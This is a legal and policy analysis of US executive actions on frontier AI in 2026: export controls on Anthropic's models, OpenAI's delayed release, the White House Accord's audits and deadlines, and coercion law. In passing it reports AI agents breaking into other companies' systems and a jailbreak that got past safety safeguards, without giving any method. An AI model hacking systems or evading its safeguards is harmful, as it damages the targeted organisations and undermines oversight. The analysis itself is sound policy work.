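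Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said officials had evaluated the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic said on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published anything that confirms or contradicts this.

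Officials had some reason to act before they were sure. On 12 June they could not know whether the same trick would unlock something more harmful, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That risk would justify a short pause while engineers checked, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the model from the public for more than two weeks if weaker models really could do the same things.

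### What Anthropic agreed to, and how access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also played a leading role in the talks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter kept the restrictions on Fable and let Lutnick change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who used the model, because it could choose the users of Mythos but not those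 of Fable.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day but still limited Mythos to selected partners.

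Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

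Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government since 2024, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had named no penalty for breach. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the requirement back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret.

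Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score for added ability. An agreed scale might have made the dispute in June more specific, although companies have an interest in how they score their own failures.

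### How export law reaches a single company

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as physical goods. Most controls depend on a public list of items and the countries to which companies need a licence to send them. Other rules cover unlisted items that could reach dangerous users.

Under some of those other rules, the bureau can write privately to a company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters, as lawyers call them, take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau has sent them fairly often to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter was of the same kind but covered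 every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this worry. It found no precedent for using the section against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.
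- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about the second ground. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Kessler answered only part of this in his testimony a month later, when he said there had been no interagency review because "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of letters about military intelligence, but his answer does not show that the department can skip the steps Congress attached to controls on emerging technology.

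A company has few ways to get a judge to decide such questions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what the department does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Challengers can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their statutory power, but those claims are harder to win.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable and employs developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued in its complaint that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

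### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The licence requirement applied to exports and transfers of the models. It could lawfully cover ordinary customers only if someone who types a question into Fable and reads the reply has received an export. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating such access as a "release" of the model, and Anthropic acted on the same reading. To test a narrower reading, Anthropic would have had to keep Fable online and risk prosecution.

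Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. A typical case is a company in California giving an engineer from India access to secret chip designs. The rule makes sense for designs, which the engineer could remember and take home.

It is less obvious how the rule applies to a chatbot. The table shows what a foreign person might receive from an AI company and how well export law fits each case.

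| What the person receives | How export law probably treats it | Relevance to Fable's customers |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model's weights | As technology, so sending it abroad is an export | None, because the weights stay on the company's servers |
| Access to the weights as an employee in the United States | As a deemed export | None, but it affects foreign researchers |
| Use of the model over the internet | As a service outside the rules, by the bureau's past reasoning | The main dispute |
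| An answer with information needed to make or use a controlled item | Arguably as technology | Covers only some answers |
| Weights that anyone may freely download | As published material, outside the rules | None, because Anthropic did not publish Fable's weights |

The bureau's past statements are the best evidence against the department's position. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applied this reasoning to Fable, whose users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

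The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation. A developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule even though it poses a similar problem, since a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review therefore doubted that the risk of distillation could turn a chatbot's replies into a release of the model.

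Rozenshtein offered a theory that avoids the problem. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could include hacking tools. An answer containing a working exploit might therefore itself be technology, and the user has plainly received it. This theory better supports controlling some of Fable's answers than cutting off users with harmless requests, such as help with a recipe. Lutnick's letter covered whole models and did not identify the controlled items that the models' answers might help someone make or use.

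In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write an existing power into law to settle doubts about it.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for published material. Harvard Law Review thought this plausible because Fable was available to the public, but the argument is weakened by the fact that people could use Fable and not copy it. A developer that publishes its weights has a much better claim to the exemption, so this kind of export control works best against closed models, which their developers can already switch off.

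The department probably had authority over the weights but not over ordinary conversations with the model. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use is an export. A public control would have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could put dangerous models into a temporary category on its list, defined by technical criteria, so that every developer would know what would attract the government's attention.

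### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Two White House offices, the science office and the one run by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asked the company to start with only a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

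OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was doing so "at their request" and that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become permanent. It complained that the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but thought that agreeing was the quickest way to a wider release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day.

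About 20 partners got access, according to Bloomberg figures in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. In its post, OpenAI says only that it told the government which partners were taking part. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first, and Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, described them as partners the administration had approved. So the government seems to have helped decide who got access.

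The security case for a delay was mixed. OpenAI said that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. On another hacking benchmark, however, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Officials had been worrying about Mythos for two months, so they had reason to want to examine Sol.

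An unnamed source told Curi that CAISI ran further tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman also talked with Lutnick and Bessent. He described a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Late on 7 July OpenAI announced it would release all three versions to the public, and it did so on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

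OpenAI said it had received a "green light" from the government. A White House official disputed this, telling Curi that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing. Legally the official was right, because nobody has identified a law that made OpenAI wait. But OpenAI had a finished model it did not want to delay, and released it only after officials stopped objecting.

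### Whether the two episodes amount to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that officials now control when developers may release their most powerful models, whatever the terms of the June order. Both episodes support this claim, but GPT-5.6 is the better example of de facto licensing because OpenAI waited for officials even though no law required it to. Commerce imposed a formal licence requirement on Fable, but only after Anthropic had released it without asking permission.

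OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It has not said that it feared export controls, and it had other reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts and the chance to influence the rules being prepared. But Kessler connected export controls with cooperation in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the route in the June order. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports of a green light, because the official who runs export controls said it to Congress.

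The White House points to the ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409. The clause did not change export law, but it was a public assurance about how the administration would treat developers. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable.

Officials can reasonably say they had little choice. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) observed that the order's testing process did not exist yet in June, and a model that finds unknown flaws in banks' and hospitals' software can do harm before Congress passes a law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical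 facts".

The complaint about the lack of such a process is more convincing. Under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant can read the standard, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Representative Gregory Meeks objected at the July hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

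Without a published standard, it is also hard to tell caution from favouritism. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation when Lutnick wrote to it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were not acting only to retaliate against Anthropic. But they made that request politely and before OpenAI's launch, whereas they gave Anthropic 90 minutes and threatened it with prosecution. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to act voluntarily, that would explain much of the difference.

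By July, an American developer with a model close to Mythos in hacking ability had good reason to satisfy officials before releasing it broadly. But two companies in one month are too little evidence to conclude that every frontier model needs approval.

Later releases, above all OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, would be a better test. The Center for American Progress published its argument in August, before either model appeared. It remains unclear whether officials delayed or cleared them, and the launches alone may not settle the question, because the White House denies that it grants permission and keeps its testing framework secret. A limited first release would also be ambiguous evidence, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative.

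## The White House Accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

In September 2026 Trump asked several companies at once for a safety promise, as Biden had in July 2023. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board supervision. Trump did not rely on a statute, and the signatories set no deadlines. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them.

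### The lunch on 29 September

Before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, according to a Quinnipiac University poll cited in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026).

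Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". Earlier that month he had rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for pledging to slow development of the most advanced models. But he had a private dinner with Amodei two days before the meeting, and afterwards he told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic".

Nearly two dozen technology executives came to lunch at the White House and talked with Trump for almost two hours. Six of them signed the Accord: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

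Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article gives no reason. The missing Amazon and Microsoft signatures matter most, because both companies train their own models and had joined the White House pledge in July 2023. Of the seven companies that first made that pledge, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Accord. But Musk signed for xAI, which had never joined the pledge.

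Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He told reporters that he had signed it as president and that it was "a form of protection". But his signature does not make the promises enforceable, and none of them commits the government to do anything. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

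### What the six companies promised

The Accord recommends four layers of controls and audits to every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The six signatories then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", in the text quoted by the conservative news site The Western Journal in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That sentence would matter most in a deception case because it is a claim by the companies about their own conduct.

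The Accord is broader than the 2023 pledge, whose signatories limited their most concrete duties to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The Accord has no such limit. It also covers models during training as well as after release, which is sensible because an agent with internet access can break into a system while its developer is still training or testing it. But the companies did not define "frontier model", so each can decide which of its models count.

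**Internal controls.** Each company promised "robust" controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The companies did not specify what level of ability would be too dangerous, how often a control may fail, or whether they would stop training if one failed. They also did not say how a developer should monitor a model after publishing its weights, when anyone can run it on their own computers. This matters for Meta and Nvidia, which have published weights.

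**An internal checking team.** The companies promised to "empower" a team to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The team needs some independence to do this well, because engineers about to launch a product have reasons to play down a fault. The Accord does not require the team to be separate from the people who build the models. It also sets no deadline for repairs and does not give the team the right to delay a release.

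Under the Accord, a company can choose either **an external auditor or an external evaluator**. External review is the biggest change for companies that have mostly tested their own models. An evaluator typically tests the model, for example by trying to get it to attack a network, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, perhaps by reading logs and interviewing staff. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method.

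The companies also did not define how independent the auditor must be. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The promise does not rule out a firm that does other work for the developer or that the developer has invested in. The companies did not settle how much an auditor may see or how often it should report. They promised to fix any failed control that an auditor finds, but not to publish the finding, tell the government or withdraw the model.

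Federal law is much stricter about company accounts. A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year. Its auditor must meet federal independence rules, and a public oversight board inspects audit firms.

Each company promised to designate an **independent board committee** to receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and to make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can ask questions that a junior safety researcher cannot, and they can dismiss a chief executive. The Accord does not define "independent", though stock exchanges do for listed companies, mainly by excluding directors with close ties to management. Even that definition may not be enough at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

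The reports in all four layers stay within the company. The team and the auditor report to the board committee, which does not have to report to anyone. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Accord without telling the public anything about its models.

The six also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could fill many of these gaps. They added that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into laws or regulations over time.

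### The order on the words "super intelligence"

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order does not mention the Accord or change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

Trump uses "superintelligence" for all of today's AI, whereas AI researchers normally use it for a hypothetical system that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. For now, his order gives the term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That includes film recommendation services as well as frontier models.

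The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed legislation defining "super intelligence". The adviser had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and suggest matching changes to other statutes. Arnold & Porter pointed out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that a change could affect which products fall under existing laws.

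A definition limited to the most capable models might suit a law based on the Accord, because it would spare small companies from hiring auditors. But if Congress also used that definition in every existing AI statute, those laws could stop covering ordinary systems used in hiring or lending.

It is unclear whether the adviser delivered the proposal on time. The order does not say whether the White House must publish it, so a lack of news would not show that he missed the deadline.

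### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He chose four people to lead it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
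- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump linked the Force to the Accord in his announcement, but in September he had already mentioned plans for an AI task force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted soon after the announcement that nothing the White House had released gave the group a role in enforcing the companies' promises.

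The choice of leaders must have looked awkward to Anthropic, because Michael had been its main opponent in the Pentagon dispute and Kupor's office had quickly blocked Claude.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It created a working group, led by Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to put the Accord into practice, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It also set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

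Michael's committee may be the most useful for safety. The White House assigned it to develop ways for companies to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" to the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Incident reports under the California and New York laws go to the states. A federal channel would let cybersecurity officials warn other possible victims. Unless Congress acts, however, participation would probably be voluntary for companies.

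The Force has 120 days, within which Clayton is to recommend how the government should oversee AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. He has to consider what existing laws allow and what Congress could add. If the period runs from the first meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. That is less than two weeks after the Accord's last deadline, so the Force may have little time to examine what the companies did unless Trump grants an extension.

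The Force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The council will study AI risk in three areas, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed as follows:

1. cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
2. biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
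3. the control of models and accountability for them.

Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would lead a risk study, presumably this one. Sacks attended the lunch where the companies promised outside audits, but he has dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", Eastland reported. His report will therefore show whether the administration's new support for independent evaluators goes beyond the Accord.

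### The deadlines set on 3 December

The Accord had no timetable for its first nine weeks. On 3 December leaders of the Force met representatives of all six signatories and agreed on dates for some of the work. The White House statement used different verbs for different tasks. The verbs in the table come from a report by CNA and from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes one sentence of the statement in full.

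| Deadline | Task | Verb | What would show that a company did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed", in CNA's words | The name of the team's head, the person it reports to, and its written powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed", in CNA's words | The auditor's name, a contract signed by that date, and a description of what the auditor may inspect |
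| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "agreed to announce" | A public document with dated steps for each kind of risk |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | "committed to having in place" | The published standards, or the auditor's confirmation that they exist and that staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" | The date of the meeting, the members' names and a summary of what they decided |

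CNA does not put the word "agreed" in quotation marks when it describes the commitments on the team and the auditor, so the word may be CNA's paraphrase. But the White House's sentence about the roadmap begins "They also agreed", which suggests that the White House had used "agreed" just before.

The promise about the board is the weakest because companies only aim to hold a meeting, so a company that does not hold one has arguably kept its word. The weaker wording is odd because a board meeting is easier to arrange than an audit. Some companies may not have found directors who count as independent, but the White House did not explain the wording.

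The Accord sets no deadline for introducing the technical controls that are its central promise. By the end of December, a company only has to announce when it plans to introduce them, and it could choose a date years away. The minimum standards due in January might describe controls that the company has not finished building.

The order of the tasks is also strange. Companies must hire auditors by 31 December but do not need minimum standards until a month later, so an auditor may start work before it has standards to check the company against. At the meeting, the companies stressed that the industry still had to develop standards for auditing internal safeguards, according to the Brazilian news site TNOnline in *EUA*. An auditor could spend the first weeks learning how the company works but could not yet give a meaningful pass or fail.

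The signatories agreed to coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. Companies could then use one set of standards, which would make their audits easier to compare. But they would be writing the standards for their own audits. Microsoft, which helped found the forum but has not signed the accord, might also help write them.

The White House also used the same statement to calm worries about recent discoveries by American AI companies that affect the security of existing encryption. Officials and the signatories said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

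### What the signatories have done so far

CNA, TNOnline and The News International do not name an auditor for any of the six companies in their accounts of the 3 December meeting in *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). A company that has not chosen one has four weeks left, including the Christmas holidays. That is enough time to sign a contract but probably not to run a careful competition between audit firms.

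Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because both had promised to use independent evaluators before the lunch, and some of the firms likely to do such work had already met CAISI. Since the Accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor, a company might try to meet the December deadline by pointing to a testing firm it already uses. That would satisfy the original text, but it would fit less well with the White House's later call for an auditor "to monitor model safety", because monitoring suggests continuous work rather than a single test before a launch.

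The deadline could have a larger effect on Meta, which was not among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements in May 2026. An outside auditor could therefore examine work that government testers had not seen under such an agreement. Nvidia was not among the five either. It mainly sells chips but also trains models, so it will have to decide how much of its business the new controls cover.

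Outsiders can check the roadmap most easily, because the companies agreed to announce it. They can check the other four tasks only if the companies or the White House choose to publish evidence. The academics who scored the 2023 pledge had the same difficulty.

### Whether the companies can police themselves

Supporters of the Accord point to the range of companies that signed. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had accepted internal controls and several layers of review. A developer may hesitate to spend money and time on audits if its rivals do not, so a joint promise removes part of the excuse for skipping them. The companies can also start without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

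The Accord also shifted the administration's position. Officials had been suspicious of many outside evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development out of fear that it could cause human extinction. Trump has now endorsed independent evaluation, which makes it harder for his officials to treat it as his opponents' political project. Journalists and members of Congress also now have specific dates to ask about. Semafor wrote that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

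Customers and courts might come to expect the same controls from companies that did not sign, and Arnold & Porter added that the standards could affect insurance coverage. Such private pressure could outlast the administration's interest in the subject.

Critics can answer that the companies face no stated consequence if they do nothing. The News International made this point about the original text, and the 3 December revision added dates but no consequence. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", but the companies choose the controls, the auditor and, through their association, the standards. Some industry leaders have asked Washington for binding rules. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista, although the document he signed suggests that regulation may make sense later.

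Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has offered finance as a model, telling the Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC had worked out risk models with the industry. But the histories of those two regulators support the critics at least as much as they support him. The Federal Reserve can examine a bank without its consent. The SEC did try a voluntary programme, which let the largest investment banks accept its supervision and use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Two of those banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he closed the programme that September.

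An AI company might take its promises more seriously than an investment bank did, especially after its agents publicly embarrassed it by hacking other firms. Amodei, who signed the Accord, still told reporters that the technology had "very real risks". Publishing the audits would answer much of the criticism, because customers and rival companies could then react to a bad result even if the government did not.

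### The FTC's inquiry and its chairman's two jobs

The FTC, the agency most likely to enforce the Accord, is already investigating two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed its inquiry into AI companies the day after the lunch, so the inquiry cannot have begun over a broken promise in the Accord. But the FTC's October demands for documents covered much the same subjects as the Accord, and a company's answers could show whether its controls were as good as it claimed.

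An FTC investigation does not mean that a company broke the law. If the staff find evidence of a violation, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case, and many companies settle by accepting a consent order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an FTC order.

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, now Meta, shows how a consent order could make something like the Accord binding. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order and accepted new terms for 20 years. These included an independent privacy committee on its board and an outside assessor whom the FTC could approve or remove. The Accord also has a board committee and an outside auditor, but the FTC has no say over either.

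Ferguson, who as FTC chairman directs the staff investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, now also helps lead the Force, which works with those companies on the Accord. In that role he answers to Trump and Wiles. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Clayton and Ferguson as the two officials who would head the Force. The FTC issued its demands on 14 October, and the Force first met the next day.

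This arrangement has advantages. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing in AI, and companies may take a deadline more seriously if one of the officials tracking it can open a case. Ferguson can also learn about technical problems from Force members who understand them better than consumer protection lawyers do.

But Congress designed the FTC as an independent commission, partly so that a president could not choose whom it pursued. A company on good terms with the White House might now expect lenient treatment, and a company in a dispute with it might suspect that an investigation was political. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because it is still fighting the Pentagon in court. These suspicions could arise even if Ferguson treats every company fairly.

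The arrangement could also make companies less open. Michael's committee wants developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks, while the FTC is asking two of those developers about past security incidents. If a company's warning could become evidence in a case, its lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. The Force could reduce this problem by deciding in advance whether Michael's committee may share such warnings with the FTC, and for what purpose.

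## What courts and Congress can do about executive pressure on AI companies

An official may ask an AI company for almost anything, including a delay that no law requires. The First Amendment forbids officials from threatening punishment to suppress speech, but that rule helps a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech and somebody sues. Congress could settle more than the courts can. Two bills introduced in July 2026 would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous model, and one of them would also limit what a president could do by other means.

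### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it sent at least 35 notices naming titles it considered objectionable to Max Silverstein & Sons, which distributed paperbacks in most of the state. In the notices, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission recommended obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done, and the firm stopped selling the books.

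The state argued that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices. The Court disagreed by eight votes to one, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It found that, in practice, the commission ran a system of informal censorship, and ruled that system unconstitutional.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with real power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) promoted to its members. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting and told them she would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to banks and insurers urging them to consider the risks of dealing with the NRA.

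The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could continue its lawsuit. A plaintiff has to show conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court found four factors useful, though none is decisive on its own: the official's words and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

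### An official telephones a developer

Take Alder, the imaginary developer that went through the process in the June order. A week before its launch, a senior Commerce Department official calls to ask for another month. He mentions that his colleagues are still deciding whether to send Alder an export notice. The four factors would apply roughly like this:

1. **Words and tone.** The official is polite, which helps him a little. But Rhode Island's commission was polite too.
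2. **Authority.** This favours Alder, because the department can impose a licence requirement by private letter with immediate effect. The same call from the White House science office would carry less weight, unless the caller seemed to speak for the department.
3. **Perception.** Alder's internal emails matter here. If its lawyers wrote that they feared the treatment Anthropic got in June, and the company postponed the launch that afternoon, a judge could infer that it felt threatened.
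4. **Consequences.** The official mentioned the notice. If he had not, Alder could argue that he didn't need to, since every developer knew about the Fable letter.

Alder could probably show that it received a threat, but it would have more trouble showing that the official meant to suppress speech. Some of the insurance in *Vullo* broke New York law, and the Court left Vullo free to enforce that law, but not to use enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy. An official who believes Alder's model can attack power stations, and offers a delay instead of a notice, is using export law for something close to its purpose.

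The case would change if the administration also wanted the model to answer political questions differently. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration might secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. Such a demand would be much closer to the conduct the Supreme Court condemned in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963) and NRA v. Vullo (2024).

### Why judges seldom hear about it

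Alder would probably not sue. A lawsuit could take years, while the delay lasts a month, and the official would still be deciding on the notice. He might also influence Alder's government contracts. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's measures, but those were public and threatened billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI complained about the request it received but complied.

In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued. The Court let them do so partly because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to fight, while the publisher has more at stake. With AI, the company under pressure is usually also the one with the most to lose, so if it gives in, only its customers and the public are left to sue.

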